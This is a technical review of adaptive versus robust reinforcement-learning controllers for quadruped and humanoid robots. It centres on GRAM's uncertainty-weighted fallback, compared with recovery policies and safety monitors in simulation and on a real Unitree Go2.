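*OCCAM* (Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor, 2024) tunes the Walk These Ways settings automatically in simulation. A network trained on simulated data uses the robot's recent motion to predict how well each combination of settings will work. The algorithm applies the most promising combination for three seconds, compares the result with the prediction and corrects the network's last layer. The network also makes predictions for untried settings, so the algorithm can rule out many of them without running them, which the bandit cannot do.

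When payloads, motor strengths and friction were outside the training range, this tuning had a crash rate of 6.3%, compared with 8.8% for settings that experts had fixed in advance. Without the correction step the rate was 6.7%, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. On a simulated race car, the same method earned more reward than the experts' settings but raised the crash rate from 8% to 13.4%. Sanghvi and colleagues report that a poor early choice can itself cause a crash, so prediction makes exploration less dangerous but does not eliminate the risk.

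Failed trials can also happen in simulation instead of on the robot. *QuadrupedGPT* (2024) used a large model that handles text and images to narrow the range for each gait setting, then tested samples from that range in simulation before the real robot moved. The settings chosen this way outperformed those tuned by experts, while settings generated directly by the model outperformed only those tuned by non-experts. The method depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the robot's surroundings.

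Most recent systems train a second network to make the choice. *Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) uses one that selects among eight gaits. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced the pilot of a similar controller with a network that sets eleven gait parameters every half second to save energy. It learned to pace at low speed and trot at high speed. In 500 simulated runs for each terrain and speed range, no robot fell on flat ground, and the highest fall rate was 2.4%, on slopes at the lowest speeds. The network had trained on the same terrains, so these fall rates measure in-distribution reliability.

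Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, give the broadest evidence that no single gait is enough. They trained one policy to perform eleven gaits over seven kinds of terrain and compared the gaits for energy use, steadiness and smoothness. Each gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and criterion. The trot, which most learned controllers converge to, used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations.

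When the gait choice and the leg control were trained together, the policy usually settled on one gait and stopped exploring the others. Bellegarda and Ijspeert therefore froze the walking policy before training the network that selects the gait, and that training took only minutes. With a depth camera, the real robot crossed a 0.7 m gap, wider than the 0.55 m maximum in training.

Some of the loss from a fixed gait therefore disappears when the robot can see what is coming. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) measured this in simulation by comparing a policy that chooses its gait with versions restricted to one:

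| Strategy | Average shortfall from the best result | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice | 5.0% | 0.711 |
| Trot only | 24.6% | 0.028 |
| Bound only | 13.3% | 0.137 |

The fixed gaits failed almost completely in their worst situations, while the automatic choice kept most of its score in all of those situations. The tests varied terrain and speed, so they give no evidence about changes a camera cannot show, such as a payload or a weak motor.

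A simpler control may be enough for some tasks. In *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (2026), a small classifier adjusts a Go2's gait on narrow terrain by selecting the duty factor, the share of each stride that a foot spends on the ground.

Other designs return the choice to the operator, who now chooses among objectives instead of risk levels. In *PROMO* (2026), the operator sets the priorities among tracking, stability and efficiency, and the policy works out the gait. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) does the same for a humanoid with two objectives, following velocity commands and yielding to pushes. As the weight moved from one objective to the other, a single policy's performance followed a smooth curve, and improving one objective usually worsened the other. The robot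 did not fall in any of these tests, so the operator was trading accuracy against compliance rather than speed against safety.

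## Falling back to robust behaviour when the dynamics look unfamiliar

GRAM (Queeney et al., first posted in 2024, journal version 2026) is designed to choose between adaptive and robust walking from the last third of a second of motion, so it needs neither the bandit's trial runs nor the pilot's attention. It extends a teacher-student controller with a measure of how unfamiliar the recent motion is and a robust gait for when that measure is high.

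### Measuring unfamiliarity with random inputs

An ordinary adaptation module turns a history $h_t$ into one latent vector. GRAM's module also takes a random input $\xi$, a list of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$\phi(h_t, \xi) = \phi_{\text{base}}(h_t) + \phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde{h}_t, \xi)$$

The term $\phi_{\text{base}}$ is an ordinary adaptation module, and $\phi_{\text{epi}}$ is the epinet, a much smaller network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The epinet's input $\tilde{h}_t$ is the history joined to the output of the base network's last hidden layer. Eight random draws of $\xi$ give eight estimates of the same latent vector. Their average $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the estimate of the context, and their variance $v_t$, summed over the vector's eight components, measures the uncertainty.

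The epinet consists of two networks of the same shape, one subtracted from the other:

$$\phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde{h}_t, \xi) = \left(\eta^L(\tilde{h}_t, \xi) - \eta^P(\tilde{h}_t, \xi)\right)^\top \xi$$

The prior network $\eta^P$ keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only $\eta^L$. Suppose, for simplicity, that each outputs a single number that does not depend on $\xi$. For a familiar history, $\eta^P$ outputs 0.3 and $\eta^L$ has learned to output the same value, so the epinet adds nothing and all the estimates agree. For an unfamiliar history, $\eta^P$ might output −0.5 and $\eta^L$ 0.1. The epinet adds $0.6\,\xi$, which gives the estimates a variance of 0.36.

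Training needs no examples of unfamiliar dynamics to produce this effect. The loss averages the squared error over the random inputs, and that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \left\| z_t - \phi(h_t, \xi) \right\|^2 = \left\| z_t - \mathbb{E}_\xi[\phi(h_t, \xi)] \right\|^2 + \text{variance over } \xi$$

where $z_t$ is the teacher's latent vector. Any disagreement between the estimates adds to the loss, so training removes it for the histories it covers. Elsewhere the two networks usually fail to cancel, though no theorem ensures that they differ by much.

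The variance therefore measures how unfamiliar a history is, not whether it fits more than one set of dynamics. For example, a familiar history might fit both a dry floor and a damp one. The loss is lowest when every estimate equals the average of the latent vectors for the two floors, so the variance is close to zero even though the friction is unknown.

Before GRAM, *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, by Brunner, Miki and colleagues, also relied on such a measure. Its quadruped controller used the uncertainty in its own latent state to walk more cautiously. GRAM instead applies a fixed formula after training.

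### From variance to adaptation weight

The formula turns the variance into the adaptation weight $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the risk level $\alpha$:

$$\hat{z}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, z_{\text{rob}} + \alpha_t\, \hat{\mu}_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\left(-\beta \max(v_t - \delta,\, 0)\right)$$

Here $z_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust vector, the latent input the policy receives whenever it trains against the adversary. Queeney and colleagues set it to zero, so the weight just shrinks the estimate. They chose zero because an untrained encoder outputs vectors close to zero. Every context's encoding therefore starts near the robust vector, and training moves it away only where adapting earns more reward.

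The constants $\delta$ and $\beta$ come from walks in familiar contexts, simulated at the end of training. The shift $\delta$ is the 90% quantile of the variances in those walks, the value that nine in ten of them fall below. The scale $\beta$ makes the weight 0.01 at the 99% quantile $q_{99}$, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 100}{q_{99} - \delta}$$

If the two quantiles are 0.02 and 0.06, $\beta$ is about 115. A variance of 0.015 then leaves the weight at 1, and a variance of 0.03 lowers it to about 0.32. The method builds in some caution even during ordinary walking, because by construction a tenth of the steps in familiar conditions have a weight below 1, and a hundredth have a weight below 0.01.

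Other quantiles shift the balance. The table adds two more invented values, 0.012 for the 75% quantile and 0.03 for the 95% quantile:

| Quantiles that set $\delta$ and $\beta$ | Familiar steps with weight below 1 | Weight at variance 0.025 | Weight at 0.03 | Weight at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% (GRAM) | 10% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 75% and 99% | 25% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 95% and 99% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
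| 90% and 95% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Lowering the first quantile makes the robot act cautiously more often on ordinary ground, while raising it delays the response to a moderately unfamiliar floor. Moving the two quantiles closer together makes the fallback more abrupt.

In the appendix to the first version of GRAM, Queeney and colleagues tested these settings with every pair of the 75%, 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles and found consistent average returns in simulation, both inside and outside the training range. The constants therefore don't need fine tuning, at least for this robot and adversary.

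The result may be flat because the variance under strange dynamics lies so far above every threshold that the exact threshold does not matter, or because the policy walks about equally well with the estimate and with the robust vector. The ablation in the final version favours the second explanation, because removing the weight lowered the far-OOD return only from 0.58 to 0.55.

### What the fallback gives up

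A high variance shows that the motion is unfamiliar, but the estimate may still be good. In the caution example, suppose the robust vector produces a caution of 0.5 and the policy's caution moves in proportion between that value and the estimate $\hat{c}$. The load needs a caution of 2, beyond anything in training:

| Estimate $\hat{c}$ | Return at weight 1 | Return at weight 0.32 | Return at weight 0 |
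|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (badly wrong) | −3.00 | −1.76 | −1.25 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | −0.04 | −1.25 |

Falling back to robust behaviour limits the damage from a bad estimate of the dynamics, but it also loses most of the benefit when the estimate is good. Learned controllers do sometimes extrapolate well on real robots. With RMA, an A1 carried twice the heaviest load used in training, and a rule that triggered the fallback for every unfamiliar load might have made it walk worse.

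The policy also isn't trained on blended vectors, because GRAM applies the adaptation weight only after training. During training the policy received either a teacher's vector or exactly zero. A weight of 0.32 shrinks the estimate to about a third of its length, and the result may resemble the vector of some other context or none at all. The policy probably received some intermediate values early in training, though, because the encoder's vectors started near zero and spread outwards.

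### Training one policy for both roles

GRAM trains the adaptive and robust gaits in the same network at the same time. The simulator runs 4,096 robots with contexts from the ordinary training range, and each update follows four steps:

1. Some robots train adaptively. The policy receives the teacher's vector $f(c)$, computed from the true context, and the robots walk without an adversary.
2. The other robots train for robustness. The policy receives the zero vector, and the adversary pushes them.
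3. PPO updates the policy on the sum of the two losses.
4. The two groups swap roles for the next update.

Each update uses 24 control steps per robot, or about half a second of walking. A robot that stays up for a full 20-second episode therefore changes roles about forty times.

Swapping roles during a walk probably helps because it trains the policy on the handover from the adaptive gait to the robust one. A robot that switches mid-stride starts from the posture the adaptive gait left it in, perhaps with its feet close together. If each robot kept one role for a whole walk, the robust gait would only ever start from its own wide stance. A real robot meets an unfamiliar floor while walking adaptively, so the fallback has to work from whatever posture the robot is in at that moment. Fixed roles lowered the far-OOD return from 0.58 to 0.46, which is consistent with this explanation, though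 the ablation does not isolate the cause.

Sharing a network between the two gaits may also make the adaptive gait somewhat more robust, because training against pushes changes weights that both gaits use. But sharing could reduce accuracy, because the network has to represent two gaits with the capacity it would otherwise use for one.

The adaptation module trains afterwards, for 5,000 updates, on walks in both roles but without the adversary. If it trained only on adaptive walks, the robust gait itself would look unfamiliar, and a robot that had fallen back to it might keep using it even on an ordinary floor. If the adversary kept pushing the robot during this training, the module would learn to be confident just after a shove, when caution is most useful.

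### Confident errors and late detection

The fallback cannot help when the variance stays low, as it does on a slippery floor until a foot slides, so the robot takes its first step there with the adaptive gait. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* that a slipping foot and a firm step can look nearly identical at the moment of contact but end very differently.

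A policy may also be unable to act on a low-variance estimate, as the oracle in Grooten and colleagues' racing experiments showed.

A broader training range raises the weight under unfamiliar conditions too. When Queeney and colleagues added frozen joints to the training set in their first version, the average weight rose in contexts outside that set because those contexts now resembled the training contexts more. This was appropriate in their simulations because the policy had also learned to handle more conditions.

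Detection also takes time. GRAM's history covers 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds, so it takes that long after the floor changes to fill with new readings. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a window length for a different kind of controller, which simulates the robot under many candidate physical settings and selects the one that best predicts recent motion. A short window makes the selection sensitive to measurement noise, while a long one includes readings from before the change. On slopes with varying friction, a window of 25 steps did best. To detect a disabled leg, the same controller used 10 steps and required the evidence to persist for three. With this detection, the real robot kept its balance and reached its goal, while without it the robot fell immediately.

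The adaptation module of Li and colleagues identified a changed body within half a second. That is a large part of the 1.4 seconds that a learned adversary needed on average to topple the ANYmal in tests by Shi and colleagues.

GRAM may react faster than these figures suggest, because it only has to detect that the recent history is unusual. If the context stays fixed within each training episode, a history that is half dry floor and half foam is unlike anything in training and could raise the variance before foam data fills the window. Many of the failures of ordinary contextual RL on the real Go2 happened at such transitions, such as the first step onto foam.

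The fallback was trained only against disturbances its adversary could produce, so it is not specifically prepared for a seized joint or an oily floor.

### Switching to a separate recovery policy

Many designers put the fallback in a separate network. A task policy controls the robot's walking, a second network scores the danger, and a recovery policy takes over when the score crosses a threshold. *UPPS-RL*, a master's thesis (Yang, 2025), built such a system for a simulated quadruped that can measure the height of the ground around it.

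The risk network outputs a score between −1 and 1. Yang trained it on walks by the task policy, labelling the ten frames before each collision, stumble or excessive tilt as increasingly risky. Up to a score of 0.8, the task policy stays in control and walks more cautiously as the score rises. Above 0.8, the recovery policy takes over. The risk network scores a set of possible headings, and the system sends the robot in the safest direction at 0.5 m/s, which on a staircase usually means back down.

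Dangerous terrain triggers the fallback in UPPS-RL, while unfamiliar motion triggers it in GRAM. A steep step of a kind the robot has often met would trigger UPPS-RL but not GRAM, and an unusual but harmless payload could trigger GRAM but not UPPS-RL.

Yang compared three versions of the system over 40 trials per terrain. All adjusted the task policy's caution, and they differed only in the recovery policy. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a fall, a severe collision or a stuck robot:

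| Terrain | No recovery policy | Baseline recovery policy | Safety-first recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps up, 12 cm | 2.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Pit, 20 cm | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pit, 25 cm | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Steps down, 12 cm | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |

On the 12 cm climb, the baseline recovery policy increased failures from one in 40 trials to seven in 40, which Yang attributes to aggressive movements during the switch. Two equally safe systems would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time, so the harm is likely but not certain. On the descent, no trial ended in a successful recovery. The robot tends to pitch over as it leaves the top step, and by then it may be too late to recover.

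On the 12 cm climb, the three versions gained safety but did not climb the steps in any trial. The task policy at its boldest fixed setting, with no recovery, climbed them in 57.5% of trials and failed in 37.5%. Changing the threshold therefore trades safety against task performance, as changing a risk level does, but the threshold acts only where the score is high.

Whether recovery succeeds depends heavily on the robot's state at handover. Yang trained the recovery policy from randomly tilted and moving starts, and in a separate test it regained control from 95% of 40 awkward starts, compared with 57.5% for the baseline. Such random starts may differ from the states in which a task policy gets into trouble. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recommends collecting states from actual handovers and measuring how often the recovery policy saves the robot from them. On the simulated Walker2d, this rate predicted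 how well recovery worked in use, but the recovery policy's training return did not.

Queeney and colleagues also tested a version of GRAM that used an uncertainty threshold to switch between separate adaptive and robust policies. Its far-OOD return was 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the single network. Neither policy was trained to take over from the other, which may explain part of the gap.

When the score fluctuates around the threshold, the robot can switch between two gaits several times a second. *DUGM-R* (2026), a navigation system for robots among pedestrians, uses a lower threshold for returning to the normal policy than for leaving it. The reward used to train its recovery policy also includes the final outcome of the task, so that the policy does not learn to avoid collisions by abandoning the trip.

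### Falling back from a camera

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to GRAM, applies the idea to vision. It trains a Unitree Go2 to cross gaps and climb platforms with a depth camera, and to walk using only body sensing when the images become unreliable. As in GRAM, one policy produces both behaviours, and a latent vector of zero selects the fallback.

The teacher trains with its terrain input sometimes replaced by zero, so it learns to walk both with and without sight of the ground. The student then predicts the teacher's terrain vector $z$ from camera images, along with a log-variance $\ell$. For each component of the vector, it minimises

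$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z - \hat{z})^2 e^{-\ell} + \ell\right]$$

This loss is lowest when $e^{\ell}$ equals the expected squared error, so the student learns how large its own errors tend to be. Unlike the epinet's variance, $e^{\ell}$ includes ambiguity. It rose while the robot was leaping over a gap, even with a clean camera, because the edge of the gap was out of view. But the student needs bad images in training, whereas the epinet needs no examples of strange dynamics.

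A small gate network uses the log-variance, among other inputs, to decide whether the terrain vector reaches the policy. Wang and colleagues made the gate either open or closed, rather than using a gradual blend like GRAM's, because the policy had trained only with the vector fully present or exactly zero. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8, which keeps it from switching rapidly back and forth. No experiment compares the two approaches on the same robot, so it is unknown whether GRAM's blend does any harm.

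Wang and colleagues tested three versions in simulation with heavily corrupted images on five ordinary terrains, using 100 episodes for each. Averaged over the terrains, the full system succeeded in 99% of episodes. A version with the same teacher but no variance estimate or gate succeeded in 85%, and a version whose teacher had never trained without vision failed in every episode. Learning the fallback gait mattered far more than detecting when to use it, consistent with the small effect of the adaptation weight in GRAM.

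On the real robot, the system coped with a covered lens, a flashlight and a waving mirror. Its failures came on stairs with strong motion blur, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. A camera failure is easier to handle than an unfamiliar payload because the joint sensors and the learned dynamics stay valid. GRAM, by contrast, has to detect unfamiliar dynamics from joint readings that those dynamics alter.

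### Predicting whether the fallback will still work

Neither GRAM's variance nor PROOF's gate indicates whether the fallback can save the robot from its present state. Feng and colleagues train a monitor for a humanoid to predict exactly this. The fallback is a fixed balancing policy, and the monitor estimates

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{0 \le k \le K} g(x_k)\right]$$

where $x_k$ is the robot's state $k$ steps after the balancing policy takes over from state $x$, and $g$ is zero or less when the robot stands still and upright. With $K = 150$ steps, the prediction covers three seconds. If $g$ is simply 0 for a stable stance and 1 otherwise, $V$ is the probability that the robot fails to recover.

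A monitor trained on ordinary walks has seen few near-falls and tends to be too optimistic about them. Placing the simulated robot in arbitrary poses does not solve this, because its feet may end up inside the floor and corrupt the physics. Feng and colleagues therefore collect the data in a loop:

1. They run the balancing policy from the states collected so far and train the monitor and an uncertainty estimate on the results.
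2. They train an explorer that steers the robot towards states with high uncertainty and away from those that the monitor confidently rates as lost.
3. They run the balancing policy from the newly found states, add the results to the data, and repeat until the explorer finds little that is new.

On the robot, the balancing policy takes over when either the predicted failure or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, and it keeps control until the robot stands still. Unfamiliar states therefore count as dangerous, as in GRAM, but the exploration has already reduced the number of unfamiliar states, so false alarms interrupt the robot's work less often. The monitor transferred to a real Unitree G1 without further training.

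However, standing still is not always safe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a G1 humanoid carries objects from a conveyor cart, and its fallback policy returns it to an upright stance without accounting for its surroundings. This could bring its arms into contact with the cart, so the monitor has to determine whether stopping is safe at that point in the task.

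Other designers add intermediate options. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) gives an acrobatic humanoid three policies: one continues the manoeuvre, one aborts it and aims for a controlled landing on the feet, and one reduces the harm from an unavoidable fall. A predictor evaluates each option from the current state, and the system gives up as little of the task as it can. Queeney and colleagues proposed several levels of robustness in the first version of GRAM, but the final version still has a single robust vector.

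## Contextual and robust methods measured on the same robot

Scores from different studies of walking robots are rarely comparable, because each team picks its own robot, training ranges and tests. Queeney and colleagues removed most of those differences. They trained a contextual policy, a domain-randomised policy, an adversarial policy and GRAM for the same simulated Unitree Go2, then ran all but the domain-randomised one on a real Go2. Zeng and Dixit also used a Go2, but they varied the risk level of only one kind of policy.

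The experiment exists in two versions. The 2024 version used only simulation. The journal version, which Queeney and colleagues published in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in May 2026, changed the task and added hardware trials. Because the set-ups differ, scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

### Four policies in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In the journal version, all four policies trained on flat, solid ground with payloads of −1 to 3 kg and moderate changes in friction, motor strength and joint calibration. The robot had to follow velocity commands of up to 1 m/s forwards, backwards and sideways.

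The near-OOD score averages the four moderate tests (payload, slope, roughness and a frozen joint), and the far-OOD score averages the harder versions of the same four, such as a payload of 9 kg instead of 6 kg. Each test changes one thing and draws everything else from the training ranges. The scores are normalised returns:

| Policy | In distribution | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
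| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The spreads that Queeney and colleagues report run up to 0.03, so a difference of 0.01 between two policies means little.

The adversarial policy's return was 0.07 lower than the contextual policy's in distribution and 0.17 higher in far-OOD conditions. If the robot spends a share $p$ of its time in far-OOD conditions and the rest in distribution, and only return matters, the adversarial policy is better when $p$ exceeds $0.07/(0.07 + 0.17)$, or about 29%. GRAM's return was only 0.02 lower in distribution and 0.16 higher in far-OOD conditions, so it is better than the contextual policy when $p$ exceeds about 11%. Both thresholds would be lower for an owner who considers a fall worse than the drop in return reflects.

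GRAM also does better than choosing at random between the contextual and adversarial policies before each walk. To match GRAM's 0.92 in distribution, this mixture would have to use the contextual policy for 71% of walks, and its far-OOD average would then be 0.47, compared with GRAM's 0.58.

In distribution, the contextual policy outperformed domain randomisation by only 0.01, a much smaller gain than Kumar and colleagues measured for RMA. One reason is that these training ranges are moderate and require little adaptation. Another may be that a domain-randomised policy can infer some of the context without a history, because it receives the joint angles and its own previous action, and the difference between them reflects some of the sag that a payload causes.

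### Where each policy starts to fail

In the 2024 version, Queeney and colleagues tested payloads in steps of 2 kg. The task was easier. The robot had to walk only forwards, at 0.5 to 1 m/s, and training varied friction between 25% and 200% of its nominal value, where the journal version went from 5% to 450%. The payload range in training was the same, −1 to 3 kg. Each score averages 25,000 simulated walks, 5,000 from each of five training runs:

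| Added payload | 0 kg | 2 kg | 4 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg | 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The contextual policy performed best with no payload and worst from 4 kg upwards, only 1 kg past the end of its training range. At 8 kg its return was 0.12, equivalent to tracking its command perfectly for 2.4 seconds of a 20-second walk and then falling. Domain randomisation, which uses no context estimate, scored 0.54 at the same load. The estimate therefore hurt performance under heavy loads, as it does in the caution example when the adaptive policy misjudges an extreme load.

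The domain-randomised and adversarial rows give the cleanest available measure of the effect of training with an adversary. Both policies receive only the current sensor readings, neither critic receives context, and the only difference is that one policy trained against pushes. This training lowered the return by 0.02 at 0 and 2 kg, but raised it by 0.04 at 6 kg, 0.31 at 8 kg and 0.53 at 10 kg.

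In the journal version, the in-distribution gap between contextual and robust policies was 0.06. The robot in that version had to walk in every direction and on a much wider range of floors, and a single cautious gait probably suits that variety less well. Queeney and colleagues did not test which of these changes widened the gap.

Changing the critic's inputs can also move a policy along the trade-off. Queeney and colleagues trained a second domain-randomised policy, giving the true context to the critic but not to the policy itself. Its return was 0.97 with no payload, 0.01 higher than the first policy's, and 0.42 with an 8 kg payload, 0.12 lower.

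The contextual policy's adaptation module normally trains on about 100,000 new samples per update. Keeping the samples from the last 10 or 50 updates, up to about five million, did not improve the policy, so a shortage of data is probably not the cause of its failures. Adding random noise to the latent vector during training raised the average return over all the unfamiliar combinations of payload and frozen joint from 0.23 to 0.34, compared with 0.67 for the adversarial policy and 0.68 for GRAM.

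### How the training set reverses the ranking

For the journal version, Queeney and colleagues retrained every policy with payloads of up to 9 kg and repeated the 9 kg test. When training had stopped at 3 kg, the adversarial policy beat the contextual and domain-randomised ones. When training reached 9 kg, the contextual policy did best and the adversarial one was too conservative. GRAM came close to the best of these policies in both cases. Its adaptation weight fell under heavy loads after training up to 3 kg, but stayed high for all payloads after training up to 9 kg.

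The 2024 version contains the same reversal for frozen joints. The first training set had none. In the second, the simulator froze one joint or none on each robot, and everything else stayed the same. The table gives the returns with no added payload:

| Policy | Frozen joints in training | Hip frozen | Thigh frozen | Calf frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | No | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial | No | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
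| GRAM | No | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Contextual | Yes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GRAM | Yes | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With a frozen calf joint, the adversarial policy outperformed the contextual one by 0.53 when neither had trained on the fault, but underperformed it by 0.09 when both had. The contextual policy gained more from the wider training because it can learn a separate gait for each fault and choose among them. The adversarial policy has no context estimate, so it had to learn a single gait that could handle healthy robots, twelve kinds of damaged robot, and pushes.

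In the upper half of the table, the adversarial policy earned 0.67 with a frozen calf, compared with 0.38 for the domain-randomised policy with the same inputs. This is surprising because the adversary only pushed the robot's body, and a push has little in common with a seized joint. A policy that has learned to recover from shoves has practised putting its feet down quickly in unplanned places, which may also help when one leg no longer swings properly.

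Training on robots with frozen joints also seemed to help the contextual policy carry heavy loads. Payloads in the second training set still went up to only 3 kg, but the policy's return with all joints working rose from 0.50 to 0.86 at 6 kg, where it tied with the adversarial policy, and from 0.12 to 0.55 at 8 kg. The frozen joints may have helped because the other legs have to carry more when one works badly. How far a single parameter lies outside its training range is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar a condition is for the policy.

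Adding frozen joints to the training set only slightly lowered the return on an undamaged robot with no payload, by 0.01 for the contextual policy and by 0.02 for the adversarial policy and GRAM. If a designer can anticipate a fault and simulate it, training a contextual policy on that fault is therefore better than relying on an adversary, at least in this simulator. The adversary is useful for conditions the designer did not anticipate.

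### Where GRAM's gain comes from

GRAM combines joint training of the adaptive and robust gaits with an uncertainty module that shifts between them on the robot. In the journal version, Queeney and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

| Policy | In distribution | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty module | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
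| GRAM with separate data (each robot keeps one role) | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The contextual policy had a return of 0.42 in the far-OOD tests. Joint training alone raised this to 0.55, and adding the uncertainty module raised it to 0.58, so joint training accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The module also lowered the in-distribution and near-OOD returns by 0.01 each, which is within the spread between runs, so its net benefit is a small improvement in the far-OOD tests.

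In the 2024 version, Queeney and colleagues named the robust vector and the uncertainty module first among the reasons for GRAM's performance and described the mixed data as an additional benefit. They ran ablations with separate data and with separate policies, but none without the module. The journal version's ablation suggests instead that the mixed data matter most.

Without the module, the policy on the robot presumably always uses the context estimate instead of the robust vector, so its robustness must come from the network weights that the two gaits share. The separate-data result is consistent with this. That version has the module and a robust gait, but each simulated robot trains in only one role, and it earned 0.09 less than the version with mixed data and no module.

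The module's small effect also fits the measured adaptation weights. In unfamiliar simulated conditions, the weight was low at certain moments but moderate on average, so GRAM kept using much of its adaptive gait. This helps in near-OOD conditions, where the adaptive gait still works.

The same pattern may explain why switching between separate policies did poorly. The adversarial policy alone scored 0.59 in the far-OOD tests, so a switch that always chose a robust policy of that quality would have scored about 0.59 too. The real switch scored 0.41, about the same as having no robust policy. If the uncertainty crosses the threshold only occasionally, the robot spends much of its time in the fragile gait and switches at bad moments.

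The experiments do not include a contextual policy trained with its true context and no robust vector while an adversary pushes half of the robots. If this policy matched 0.55, the robust vector would not contribute to the training gain, and designers could simply add pushes to teacher-student training. If it did worse, the robust vector would be helping by keeping the two kinds of training separate.

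### 105 trials on a real Go2

Queeney and colleagues then ran the contextual policy, the adversarial policy and GRAM on a real Go2. The robot had to walk six metres at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. There were seven scenarios and five trials per policy in each, which makes 105 trials. Every policy reached the goal in every trial of the four moderate scenarios, so the comparison there is of average time in seconds:

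| Moderate scenario | GRAM | Adversarial | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 7.95 | 8.07 | 8.62 |
| Frozen back hip | 7.70 | 8.79 | 9.33 |
| 5° downhill | 6.97 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| 5° uphill | 10.03 | 10.92 | 12.51 |
| Average | 8.17 | 8.71 | 9.38 |

GRAM had the lowest average time in all four scenarios, but its lead varied a lot. Downhill, the three policies were within a tenth of a second of each other. In the nominal scenario, GRAM led the adversarial policy by 0.12 seconds, less than the 0.18-second spread in the adversarial policy's times. GRAM was a quarter of a second faster with a frozen hip than without one. A frozen joint is unlikely to help a robot walk, so an uncontrolled factor, such as battery charge, may shift the times by about that much. GRAM's lead of about a second with the frozen hip and on the uphill slope is too large to explain that way.

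The three difficult scenarios caused failures, and the table gives the number of trials in which the robot reached the goal:

| Difficult scenario | GRAM | Adversarial | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The gap between the adversarial and contextual policies is solid evidence that one is more reliable, because two equally reliable policies would differ by that much less than once in a thousand experiments. The gap between GRAM and the adversarial policy is not solid evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five. If the three scenarios are equally hard, 15 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%.

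The contextual policy's five failures with 9 kg agree with the 2024 simulations, in which its return was already 0.12 at 8 kg. They contrast with Kumar and colleagues' A1, which carried 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg. Queeney and colleagues point out that earlier work usually trained on a broad set of environments, while they trained only on flat ground. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of adaptation outside a narrow training set, but not of the best possible contextual controller.

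The slippery surface, a whiteboard, is less clearly far-OOD. Training in the journal version covered friction down to 5% of nominal, so the whiteboard's friction may have been within the training range. The unfamiliar part was probably the change of surface partway through the walk, since many of the contextual policy's failures came just as the robot first stepped onto the foam or the whiteboard.

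### Whether the real floor was in distribution

The contextual policy was the slowest of the three in the nominal trial, by more than half a second, although the conditions should have suited it. The real robot was walking on an ordinary floor with no load, and the contextual policy had the best in-distribution return in both versions of the simulated experiment.

The difference in walking direction between the simulated and hardware tests does not explain the reversal. The journal version's simulated return averages over commands in every direction, while the real robot only walked forwards, at the fastest speed in the training range. But the 2024 version used only forward commands between 0.5 and 1 m/s, and the contextual policy still beat the adversarial one, by 0.97 to 0.94.

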